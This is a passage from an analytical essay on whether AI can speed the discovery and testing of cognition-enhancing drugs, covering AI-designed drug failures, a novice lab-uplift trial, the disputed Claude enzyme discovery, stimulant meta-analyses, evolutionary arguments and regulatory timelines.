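| REC-994 | Cerebral cavernous malformation (abnormal blood vessels in the brain) | Compared pictures of treated and untreated cells | Its developer dropped it in 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit |

These four failures show that a brain drug found faster can still fail, but they are too few to show whether AI picks better drugs than people do. At Chancellor's 5.3% success rate for neurology, four ordinary candidates would all fail about 80% of the time. Even if AI had tripled that rate, all four would fail about half the time. The four are also well-known cases, not a complete list, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

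Ulotaront is the most instructive example for enhancement. Its developers placed mice in a chamber full of sensors, and software learned to recognise the patterns of behaviour that existing psychiatric drugs produce. They could then look for new compounds that produced similar patterns, even without knowing which protein a compound acted on. In the Phase 3 trials, the drug showed no clear advantage over placebo. Patients on placebo improved a lot, and the developer blamed this for the result, so the mouse test may not have been at fault. But the method would be harder to use for an enhancer, because there is no strong enhancer whose effects on mice the software could learn to recognise.

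None of these four drugs was meant to improve reasoning in healthy people. Healthy volunteers do take AI-designed drugs in Phase 1 trials. For example, 78 took rentosertib, but researchers in that trial were checking its safety and how the body handled it. Companies could add a short reasoning test to some of these trials at little cost. This might reveal a brain drug that happens to improve reasoning, although trials of a few dozen people would detect only large effects.

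### Help at the laboratory bench

Most of the gains so far come from work on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models also help people who do experiments by hand. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A randomly chosen half had access to the leading models of mid-2025, while the other half could use the internet but not language models. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instructions for the experiments.

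The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks used in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have reliably detected even a doubling of the completion rate. Under the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 330 people in each group.

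Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. People with language models also got further through nearly every stage of the tasks. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). So the models may have made no difference, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

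The participants' chat records help explain this. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn to handle a pipette by watching someone do it.

Similar help made a far larger difference on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The gap between the two studies supports the view that hands-on work is harder for AI to speed up, although the studies had different participants and tasks.

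The trial is weaker evidence about AI's effect on professional neuroscientists. They already know how to culture cells, and would want help with choosing experiments or interpreting surprising results, which the trial did not test. The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, but a beginner using them would still need to practice pipetting.

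Robots could take over some of the manual work. In a project by OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks, an AI model designed experiments and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Robots are well suited to experiments that involve moving small volumes of liquid thousands of times. But much of neuroscience involves operating on animals, training them and placing electrodes in living tissue, which is harder to automate.

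### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic offered the most ambitious example yet of AI doing biology. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company said Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery isn't about the brain, but it closely resembles the kind Amodei's argument relies on, since CRISPR was also first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

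*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Anthropic's team asked Claude agents to search 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for such an enzyme sat beside a row of repeated DNA sequences. Human scientists then found in laboratory experiments that infected bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats.

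About 950 agents completed the search in 21 hours, picking out 3,500 enzymes and narrowing them to the 20 most promising. Anthropic says an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this kind of analysis, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. By that estimate, the search was perhaps 10 to 100 times faster. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and the work had not been peer-reviewed.

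Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that other scientists had already described the enzyme in a viral genome in 2021, but had not reported the repeats or a neighbouring gene. Anthropic also tested how reliably its models notice the repeats. When researchers pasted the DNA into the prompt, the four most capable of seven models spotted the repeats at least 90% of the time. When the models had the same DNA in files, along with analysis tools, one of them spotted the repeats only 32% of the time. In many of its attempts, it never read a long enough stretch of DNA to see them.

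Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that people there had contributed more knowledge and direction to the search than the announcement suggested.

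NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic has said it did not train the model on users' conversations, and that there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's work. Independent discovery is plausible, because a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside another family of enzymes in the same week, using a different AI model, one trained only on DNA.

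Mestre's point about human direction is harder to dismiss. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that the paper's lead author had worked in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Finkelstein counts four of the six authors as senior experts in the field. They knew reverse transcriptases were a promising place to look and could recognise a good candidate when an agent reported one. A team without that background might have got much less from the same agents.

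The dispute also affects estimates of how much time AI saved. If Mestre had already described the system in his dissertation, he would probably have published it soon anyway, and Claude brought the finding forward by months at most. In that case, the speed of the search is a poor measure of how much AI sped up the research. Gustavo Sudre, who studies brain imaging and AI at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in turning an "interesting pattern" into "useful knowledge". Here, that would mean learning what the repeats do, which the agents could not work out from the DNA alone.

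### Faster steps and faster progress

Making one step much faster can leave the speed of the whole project almost unchanged. Instant thinking, for example, would shorten the laboratory cycle only from ten days to seven. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project goes 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require AI to eliminate at least 90% of the project's time, including most of the time spent on experiments.

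The number of discoveries could still rise faster than this, because scientists who spend less time on analysis can run more projects at once. They would then need more laboratory space, animals and trained staff. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots "aren't really close" to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Until robots can do these tasks, the number of trained staff will limit how many extra projects a field can take on.

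Anthropic observes in its post on protein design that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where researchers can check results quickly. Its main example is mathematics, where agents are solving several long-standing problems a month. Unlike a proof, a claim about how neurons produce reasoning may take years of experiments to check, so progress in mathematics is weak evidence about progress in neuroscience.

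Counts of papers, hypotheses or drug candidates would not show a tenfold rise in discoveries either, because AI makes them easier to produce whether or not they are any good. A better measure would be the number of major findings each year that other laboratories have reproduced and now use in their own work. An independent panel could choose the findings without knowing how much AI had contributed.

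If Amodei is right that biology now produces about one major discovery a year, a tenfold rise would be easy to see by counting them. Assuming discoveries occur independently, a year with five or more would come less than once in 250 years at the present rate, but 97% of years would have that many at ten times the rate. However, major discoveries are hard to recognise in time. Biologists took about 25 years to see what CRISPR could do, for example.

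For drugs, the panel could count the new brain targets each year for which a drug had passed Phase 2, where most candidates fail. This count would be harder to inflate, because a drug passes only if it appears to help patients, but it would respond slowly. On the baseline calendar, a drug finishes Phase 2 eight years after work on its target begins. A tenfold rise in good targets starting in 2028 would therefore not show up until about 2036, or a couple of years sooner if AI shortened the early stages, as it seems to have done for rentosertib.

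## How large an effect could a drug have?

A tenfold rise in good drug targets would do little for human reasoning if no drug could improve it by more than a few IQ points. The best evidence on what drugs can do comes from modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, three prescription stimulants that healthy people already take to study or work. Their effects on rested adults are small.

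### What existing drugs do for rested adults

Roberts, Jones and colleagues pooled 47 studies of these drugs in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020). The volunteers, who were about 25 on average, took a single dose or a placebo and then did tests of memory, attention and mental control. The table gives each drug's average effect across all the tests and the kinds of test on which it helped. The last column shows a shift of the same size on an IQ scale.

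| Drug and type of test | Effect size in SD (plausible range) | Same shift in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, all tests | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | 2 |
| Modafinil, replacing old information in mind with new | 0.28 (0.02 to 0.54) | 4 |
| Methylphenidate, all tests | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | 3 |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 (0.20 to 0.65) | 6 |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 6 |
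| Methylphenidate, holding back an automatic response | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 4 |
| Dextroamphetamine, all tests | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | 3 |

None of these is a measured gain in IQ, and the team had no separate category for reasoning. Dextroamphetamine has the same average effect as methylphenidate, but its studies disagree so much that the true effect could be zero or as high as 7 points. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement, but their data don't rule one out.

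Modafinil's best result may be a fluke too. The team compared modafinil with placebo on eight kinds of test, and a drug with no effect would have about a one-in-three chance of seeming to make a difference on at least one. Methylphenidate's gains in recall and sustained attention are much less likely to be flukes. But all the true effects may be smaller than the table suggests, because 22 papers did not report usable figures and many of those found no benefit.

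Other reviews report similar figures. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) pooled 19 trials and found an effect of 0.10 SD, or 1.5 IQ points. In *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, Ilieva found that methylphenidate and amphetamine improved memory after a delay by a medium-sized amount. She also found signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished, and concluded that the overall benefit was probably modest. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reports that the media have compared such pills to miracle drugs and steroids for the brain.

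Newer research gives no reason to raise these estimates. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (2025) describes a trial in which 75 people studied for an exam one day and took it the next. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another before the exam, and a third took only placebo. The groups' grades did not differ. But with about 25 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 SD or larger, so it doesn't rule out the smaller gain in recall that Roberts and colleagues found. *Study: Ritalin improves numeric memory but not overall cognition in non-ADHD adults* (Setionago, 2025) describes another study, in which a low dose of methylphenidate improved accuracy on some memory tasks but not cognition overall.

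Easy tests may hide part of the benefit. If healthy volunteers get nearly everything right without a drug, they have little room to improve, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. Reviewers of modafinil studies argue in PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015) that the drug looked considerably better once they took this into account. But Roberts and colleagues used the hardest version of a test whenever a study reported several, and still found small effects.

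### More effort, less careful thinking

In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults a much harder task. Each problem showed 10 or 12 items with different weights and values, and participants had four minutes to choose the most valuable set they could without going over a weight limit. Taking the items with the most value for their weight often misses the best set, so the task rewards systematic thinking. Each participant took all three stimulants and a placebo, one on each of four days at least a week apart, without knowing which they were taking.

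Participants found the best set only about half the time, so they had plenty of room to improve, but the drugs did not help. They found it slightly less often on the drugs, though that difference could be due to chance. The average value of the sets they chose fell by a small but statistically significant amount. They also spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt on methylphenidate and made six more moves (adding or removing an item). On dextroamphetamine they spent about 19 seconds longer and made seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could be due to chance.

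Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the value gained per move, and this fell on all three drugs. Part of the fall follows from the definition, because anyone who makes extra moves without finding a better set gains less per move. But participants on a drug also put together a first full set that had less in common with the best one, which is harder to explain by the definition. They seem to have searched less systematically from the start.

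People whose quality of effort was above average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who were below average tended to rise above it. Someone who has an unusually good day will probably score closer to average the next time, but that alone would not push them below it. The experiment was small and used doses at the high end of medical use, so other teams should repeat it before anyone relies on the result. If the reversal holds up, these stimulants are a poor choice for the able people whose decisions matter most during the AI transition.

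A study of children suggests that stimulants instead affect wakefulness and reward. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) analysed brain scans of 5,795 children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. These children differed from the others in brain networks involved in wakefulness and reward, in a pattern that resembled the effect of longer sleep. The networks that direct attention did not differ significantly.

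Children with ADHD who took a stimulant had better grades and test scores than those who didn't, and children who slept too little had better grades if they took one. Other children reacted faster on stimulants but did no better at school or on the tests. Doctors and parents decided which children took the drugs, so other differences between the children may have affected the results. Still, the findings are consistent with stimulants relieving everyday lapses and doing little for reasoning. People may misjudge whether a stimulant has helped them. Kay and colleagues cite earlier work in which high performers on stimulants did no better but believed they had.

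### From a test score to general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for what the tests have in common, and IQ tests estimate it by combining scores on many different tasks. A drug that improves performance on one of those tasks changes only a small part of the total score.

Suppose an IQ test averages ten subtests, and every pair of subtests has a correlation of 0.5. Methylphenidate's effect on recall is 0.43 SD. A drug that raised scores on one subtest by that much and left the other nine unchanged would add just under 1 IQ point. The same gain on all ten would add almost 9.

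Even a gain on every subtest would not prove that general intelligence had risen, because practice and effort also raise scores without increasing the complexity of the ideas a person can understand. For example, a stimulant that made bored volunteers more persistent could raise their scores on a whole set of dull tests without making them better at solving hard problems.

### Why the ceiling may be low

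Algernon's law, the evolutionary argument against easy gains in intelligence, has a more careful version. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, ask of any proposed enhancement why people have not already evolved to be that way. They accept three kinds of answer:

- The trade-offs have changed, as with the cost of feeding a brain, which makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy.
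- People want something that natural selection does not favour. A trait that sharpened thinking but lowered fertility would tend to die out, yet some people might gladly have it.
- Natural selection could not produce the change, but people can because they have tools and materials that it lacked.

Stimulants do not clearly meet any of these conditions. They help people stay awake, but sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore advise caution about using drugs to reduce sleep.

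There might be a better answer for a drug that improves concentration. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, point out that our ancestors had to watch for predators and enemies, while many people now spend hours on a text or a spreadsheet and might gladly give up some awareness of their surroundings for better focus. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment that found a similar kind of trade-off. Electrical stimulation of one brain area helped people learn numerical material but made it harder for them to use it automatically, and stimulating another area had the opposite effects.

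The essayist Gwern Branwen, who sometimes takes modafinil, uses Algernon's law to judge claims about drugs and supplements. He is most suspicious when someone claims a large benefit, no side effects and a simple mechanism. He thinks modafinil may be an exception because it seems to make people burn more calories, a drawback that matters less today.

One critic of Branwen's essay objects that natural selection can get stuck. For example, three genes might each have a common version and a rare one, where the rare versions help only a person who has all three. Each rare version is slightly harmful on its own, so it never spreads, and the better combination almost never appears. A treatment could change the effects of all three genes at once. Branwen replies that his rule excludes only simple fixes, and that real biology usually offers many routes to an improvement.

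The critic's example also shows why such a treatment would be hard to find. Among 1,000 possible changes there are about 166 million sets of three, far too many to test in people. An AI with an accurate model of the brain could search them, but nobody has such a model.

Another reason to expect little from a single drug is that thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on intelligence, while most drugs act on one protein or a few. If 10,000 variants, each as common as its alternative, contributed equally and together explained half of the variation in IQ, one copy of a variant would raise or lower IQ by only about 0.15 points.

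This argument is weaker than it looks, because a drug can change a protein's activity far more than a common variant does. Statins often cut LDL cholesterol by a third or more, while common variants in the gene for the protein they block shift it by only a few per cent.

A bigger obstacle is that many of these variants have their effect while the brain is growing. The genes involved mostly affect how neurons grow, branch and connect. By adulthood most of the brain's large-scale wiring is in place, and a pill that changes the level of a chemical messenger for a few hours leaves that wiring largely unchanged. Similarly, growth hormone can make some short children taller, but it can't make adults taller once their bones have stopped growing.

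### Why it may be higher

Benson-Tilsen points out that some people learn about three times as fast as others, though their brains are made of the same kinds of cells, so human biology doesn't limit everyone to average ability. But these differences show only what a brain can do if it develops that way, and an adult's brain has already developed.

But brains are less fixed than bones. When adults learn a skill, connections between neurons grow stronger, and some nerve fibres gain extra myelin, the insulation that speeds up their signals. Some proposals for making adults smarter aim to boost these processes.

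One target is the dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. Research on human brain tissue has linked higher IQ scores to longer dendrites with more branches. These differences explained about 25% of the variation in scores, which is a correlation of 0.5. If the whole link were causal, a drug that increased dendrite growth by one standard deviation would add about 7.5 IQ points.

A brain feature linked to higher intelligence may not cause it. For example, people with larger brains have somewhat higher IQ scores on average, but this correlation shrinks or disappears between siblings, which suggests that much of it comes from differences between families. A drug could therefore reproduce such a feature without making anyone more intelligent.

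More drastic proposals would add neurons. In mice with brain injuries, scientists have turned some of the brain's support cells into working neurons. In a healthy brain, new cells might connect in the wrong places and cause seizures, and many signals that make cells grow also contribute to cancer. Some supporters therefore prefer treatments that strengthen the brain's response to learning over ones that only stimulate growth. None of these proposals includes a reliable estimate of how many IQ points it would add.

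Another possibility is to give the brain more energy. This could help today's adults, unlike several of the changes that Bostrom and Sandberg imagine, such as a longer period of brain growth in infancy. Studies have found that higher blood sugar improves performance on demanding tasks. The brain also seems to handle hard tasks partly by diverting energy from less busy regions, so a larger supply might help. But if energy were the main limit on intelligence, genes that control cells' energy supply should stand out in genetic studies of intelligence, and they don't.

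Amodei's idea of returning the adult brain to a more plastic state would change the wiring itself. There is also a plausible answer to Bostrom and Sandberg's question of why evolution hasn't already made this change. Stable wiring protects what a person has learned, which would have suited people whose world changed little during their lives. Someone today may have more to gain from relearning.

But plasticity only makes a brain easier to change. Researchers would still have to discover what kind of training makes an adult better at reasoning. The treatment could also weaken existing skills, so a senior scientist or official might lose some of the expertise that makes their judgement valuable.

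### Are weak enhancers an easier first step?

Benson-Tilsen thinks it would usually be a mistake to develop a weak enhancer first and let researchers use it while they work on a stronger one. He counts a gain of less than 1 SD as weak and more than 2.5 SD as strong. In his view, the hard part is finding out what raises general intelligence at all. Researchers who knew that could probably take the same method further, so a weak method that works is likely to be an early version of a strong one. His example is choosing embryos by their genetic scores, which produces small gains today, but the same knowledge could guide much larger genetic changes.

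He expects other weak methods to improve something narrower, such as alertness or focus. The gains from many of them would not add together, because taking more stimulants eventually makes thinking worse. Developers would also struggle to prove that a small gain was real. Even a proven method might not spread, just as many adults don't get a good night's sleep, which is also a weak enhancer.

He also calculates that a drug's strength matters more than the number of users for producing more extremely able people. The number of people with an IQ above 160 would rise about 1.6-fold if a random tenth of the population gained 0.5 SD, but about 50-fold if only one person in a hundred gained 3 SD. By the same method, giving a tenth of the population a gain of 0.21 SD, methylphenidate's average effect, would raise the number by only 14%, even if the whole gain were in general intelligence.

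The least secure part of Benson-Tilsen's case is the claim that a weak method can usually become a strong one. Adding iodine to salt improves mental development where people lack iodine, but more of it does not help people who already get enough. A drug could likewise have a real benefit that soon reaches its limit. Benson-Tilsen accepts that fixes for a deficiency work only once, and he allows that treatments with very different mechanisms might add up. Five that each added 0.2 SD would together add 15 IQ points if none interfered with the others. He is not very confident in his conclusion, and says that a new weak method that clearly worked and could reach many people would almost demolish it.

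### What would show that a large effect is possible?

Even a small trial could detect a large effect. The volunteers should be rested adults who already reason well, so that a gain could not come merely from waking them up or correcting a deficiency. They should take several kinds of reasoning test that they have never practised, hard enough that even the best of them get many questions wrong. A gain of 1 SD on every test, repeated by an independent team, would be convincing. Adding a task like the one Bowman and colleagues used would help show whether people were thinking better or only working longer.

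Genetics could provide an earlier clue. Drug companies had good reason to expect that blocking a protein called PCSK9 would lower cholesterol, because people born with mutations that disable it have unusually low cholesterol. The equivalent for reasoning would be a mutation that makes carriers reason far better than their siblings, with no serious drawback. Many single mutations cause severe intellectual disability, but none has been well established to add 15 IQ points. If researchers compared the DNA and test scores of millions more people and still found no such mutation, a drug with a single target would look less likely to have a large effect.

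Treatments that make the brain more plastic need a different test. Researchers could give adults the treatment and see whether they learn something people usually master only in childhood, such as speaking a new language without a foreign accent. Success would show that the treatment had reopened a period of easy learning. Researchers would then have to train people in reasoning and test them on problems unlike any they had practised. If people improved only on the practised problems, the treatment would be a valuable aid to learning but would not have raised their general intelligence.

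## How short could human testing be?

On the baseline calendar, a successful brain drug spends 8.5 of its 12.5 years in human trials and regulatory review. AI has so far saved time mainly in the four years before that. An enhancer could reach people in much less than 12.5 years only if trials and review also get shorter.

### What faster discovery saves on its own

Suppose a drug takes 12 years, 5 of them before human trials, and AI makes only the work before trials ten times as fast. Those 5 years shrink to six months and the other 7 don't change, so the whole project takes 7.5 years, which is 1.6 times as fast. On the baseline calendar, which has 4 years before human trials, the project would take 8.9 years, or 1.4 times as fast.

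Shorter trials would help more. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) estimates that reforms it announced in June 2026 could halve the time trials take, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). The reforms have barely begun, so this is still a hope. If they did halve trial times and the early steps also went ten times faster, the baseline would fall to 5.4 years, and a two-month review would bring it to about 4. Speeding up the whole process tenfold would leave only about 10 months for all human testing and review.

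### Do better drugs mean faster trials?

Amodei expects very effective drugs to need only short trials, while Teslo treats a drug's quality and the speed of its trial as separate. Amodei is right about the part of a trial that measures benefit, because larger effects can be detected with fewer people. Under the usual statistical standards, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people, or about 15.7/*d*², where *d* is the effect size in standard deviations (SD), 1.96 reflects a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test, and 0.84 reflects an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A centre that tested 20 volunteers a week would need about 39 weeks to test two groups of 392 for an effect of 0.2 SD, but less than two weeks to test two groups of 16 for an effect of 1 SD.

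If the drug wears off within a day or so, researchers can use fewer people by giving every volunteer the drug on one day and a placebo on another, as Bowman and colleagues did with stimulants, and comparing each person's two scores. The study then needs about 15.7 × (1 − *r*) / *d*² people in total, where *r* is the correlation between a person's scores on two days. If *r* is 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes about 79 people instead of 784. At 20 tests a week, the study would last two months.

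This is the best argument for a short timeline, and it doesn't depend on the drug being exceptionally effective. Healthy volunteers are also easier to find than patients with a particular disease. To check whether the benefit fades as the body gets used to the drug, researchers could have volunteers take it daily for a month or two and then retest them.

Practice raises test scores, so half the volunteers have to take the drug first and half the placebo first. A treatment that changes the brain permanently can't be tested this way, because nobody can return to their earlier state for the comparison. Checking whether higher scores lead to better decisions at work might take months or years.

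### Safety takes a year, however good the drug

Regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on many testing standards through a body called ICH. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out how many people should normally take a long-term drug before approval. It covers drugs for conditions that don't threaten life and that people take for more than six months, either continuously or on and off. It was not written for enhancers, but it is the closest standard available. Regulators generally expect:

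- about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total, including for short periods
- 300 to 600 people to have taken it for six months
- 100 people to have taken it for at least a year.

These numbers are no lower for a more effective drug. If a drug had an effect of 1 SD, a company could prove its benefit in 32 people but would still need safety data from 1,500. It could recruit them faster by opening more centres, but it couldn't shorten the required year of use.

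A company can usually apply for approval with six months of data. In the United States and Japan, it must add the twelve-month data before approval, while the European Union accepts them afterwards. For drugs that get a priority review, the United States requires the twelve-month data in the first application, so the company has to wait longer before it applies.

Even trials this large can miss serious side effects. If none of 100 people has one in a year, ICH considers it reasonably certain that the true rate is no higher than 3%. That could still mean 30,000 people among a million users. A harm that affects one user in 1,000 has a 78% chance of showing up at least once among 1,500 people, but doctors could easily dismiss a single case as coincidence.

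For an enhancer, regulators would probably want more data. The guideline allows for larger safety studies when the benefit is small, when only some of the people treated will benefit (as with some preventive drugs for healthy people), or when the size of the benefit is uncertain because the trial used a surrogate endpoint. A pill that added a few points on a reasoning test could meet all three conditions. Healthy people would also have less reason than cancer patients to accept a serious risk, because they can turn down the pill without leaving a disease untreated.

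A weak drug may therefore face a long wait even though researchers can detect its effect quickly. The guideline would not cover a treatment that people took only once or for a few weeks. But if such a treatment reshaped the brain, regulators would have good reason to follow the volunteers for years, because stopping the treatment would not undo the change.

### Animal studies that run alongside

Before people take a new drug for up to two weeks, companies usually give it to animals for at least as long. Regulators generally expect six months of dosing in rodents and nine in another species, such as dogs, before people take it for more than six months. These longer studies can overlap with human trials if the animals have always been on the drug longer than the volunteers, so they need not add nine months to the total testing time.

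The test for cancer risk is harder to fit in. For drugs that people will take for six months or more, regulators often want a study in which rats receive the drug for two years. With planning and analysis, the whole study takes closer to three. A company in a hurry would have to start it before knowing whether the drug works, or persuade regulators that the study would add nothing to what they already know.

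The FDA is trying to reduce animal testing, but an enhancer would benefit less than most drugs. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the plan behind the June reforms, lists draft guidance on antibodies, on certain cancer drugs and on alternatives to animal tests. Antibodies are large molecules that mostly fail to cross the blood–brain barrier, so a brain drug is more likely to be a small molecule. Companies have usually had to test small molecules in two species, though the plan allows for one in some cases. The plan bases the amount of testing on who will take the drug and how well scientists understand its target. Severely ill patients and familiar targets justify less testing, but an enhancer would probably have healthy users and a new target.

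### What the COVID vaccines show

Amodei's main example of a fast programme is the COVID vaccines. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use in December. The main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine enrolled more than 43,000 people and reached its final result in under four months. By then 170 volunteers had caught COVID, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The table compares the conditions that made this possible with those an enhancer would face.

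| Condition in 2020 | Would it hold for an enhancer? |
|---|---|
| Earlier work on related viruses had shown which protein to target | No, because nobody has a proven target for better reasoning |
| The trials produced a clear result within months | Partly: tests are even quicker, but what the scores mean is less clear |
| Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked | Only if a government wanted an enhancer badly enough |
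| Companies overlapped the trial phases, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived | Yes, if someone would pay for the extra risk |
| People needed two doses a few weeks apart | Unlikely, because most enhancers would need repeated use |
| The disease was killing thousands of people a day | No, because healthy people can safely wait |

The last two conditions matter most for safety testing. The FDA asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the final dose, far less than the year regulators expect for a long-term drug. It accepted this because more people would have died during a longer wait. The large trials still missed a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, which doctors recognised only after millions of people had received the vaccines.

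US law also allows emergency authorisation only when the emergency involves a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. A government worried about the AI transition could not use it to release a pill for better reasoning unless Congress changed the law.

An enhancer's developer could still copy the way companies overlapped their work, by recruiting for the next trial before the last one ended, manufacturing the drug early and sending data to regulators in batches. This would remove much of the idle time between trials without shortening any participant's safety test. It would also waste a lot of money whenever a drug failed, and most do.

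### Starting human trials sooner

Before a first human trial in the United States, a company submits an application to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. HHS reports that much of the delay comes before and after those 30 days. Companies that ask the FDA for a preliminary meeting apply an average of 380 days after the request. Ethics review and contracts with hospitals can then take up to 13 months before the first volunteer enrols.

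Companies could easily avoid some of this delay. They sometimes supply more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps in storage, though they need only enough to cover a short first trial. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies would save 6 to 12 months by producing only the data this stage requires. In September the FDA (2026) announced a pilot scheme in which 8 to 10 companies will each work with a research institution and submit their applications in parts.

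Harpreet Singh, who used to run one of the FDA's cancer divisions, doubts that the agency can fix most of the problem. In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*, she said that the major delays occur at the hospitals and clinics that run the trials. The HHS figures support her, since contracts and ethics review can take more than ten times as long as the FDA's 30-day review. HHS is considering a rule that would have one ethics board review a trial for all its sites, but this would help large trials more than a first study at one centre.

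Companies can already avoid some of the wait by running trials abroad. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the company then notifies the national regulator. The regulator can inspect or stop a trial but doesn't repeat the committee's scientific review, Teslo explains. HHS says trials there can begin within 70 days of the final plan. Teslo estimates that Australia is about twice as fast as the United States, though her figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. In China, Phase 1 trials take an average of seven months, compared with 17 or more in the United States, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials*.

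Saving ten months in a 12.5-year calendar could add up, because an enhancer's developer may have to try many molecules in people and could save that time on each one. If ten candidates went through Phase 1 one after another, the total saving would be more than eight years.

### One large trial or two?

The FDA traditionally wanted two large trials that both showed a benefit. In February 2026, two of its leaders, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus supporting evidence would become the normal standard. They argued that scientists now understand drug mechanisms well enough to judge a result without repeating the whole trial. About 60% of the first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had already relied on one study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals*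 (2026). Janet Woodcock, the FDA's former drug director, expected the change to matter mainly for common diseases, because the agency already accepted single trials for many cancers and rare diseases.

Both officials have since left. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) reports that one trial with supporting evidence is a routine option in the agency's later draft, but not the default. The acting commissioner wrote that an earlier article by the two officials had not stated FDA policy.

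An enhancer might not qualify for the shorter route. Prasad and Makary said the FDA could still ask for more trials when a drug has a vague mechanism or when the outcome is short-term, unstable or a surrogate. A reasoning score taken a few hours after a pill is short-term, and it varies with sleep and mood. Measuring effects this soon makes enhancers quick to test, but it could also lead regulators to ask for a second trial.

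There is a good statistical reason to want a second trial. According to Prasad and Makary's figures, a drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in two. If companies tested 1,000 useless enhancers produced by AI, about 25 would pass a single trial and probably none or one would pass two. A second trial becomes more useful as AI produces more candidates, unless AI also gets better at picking the ones that work.

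Running a second trial costs more money and requires more volunteers, but it doesn't have to add time, because a company can run both trials at once. If each trial lasts two months, even running them one after the other would add little to the year that safety testing takes.

### Reviews in weeks instead of months

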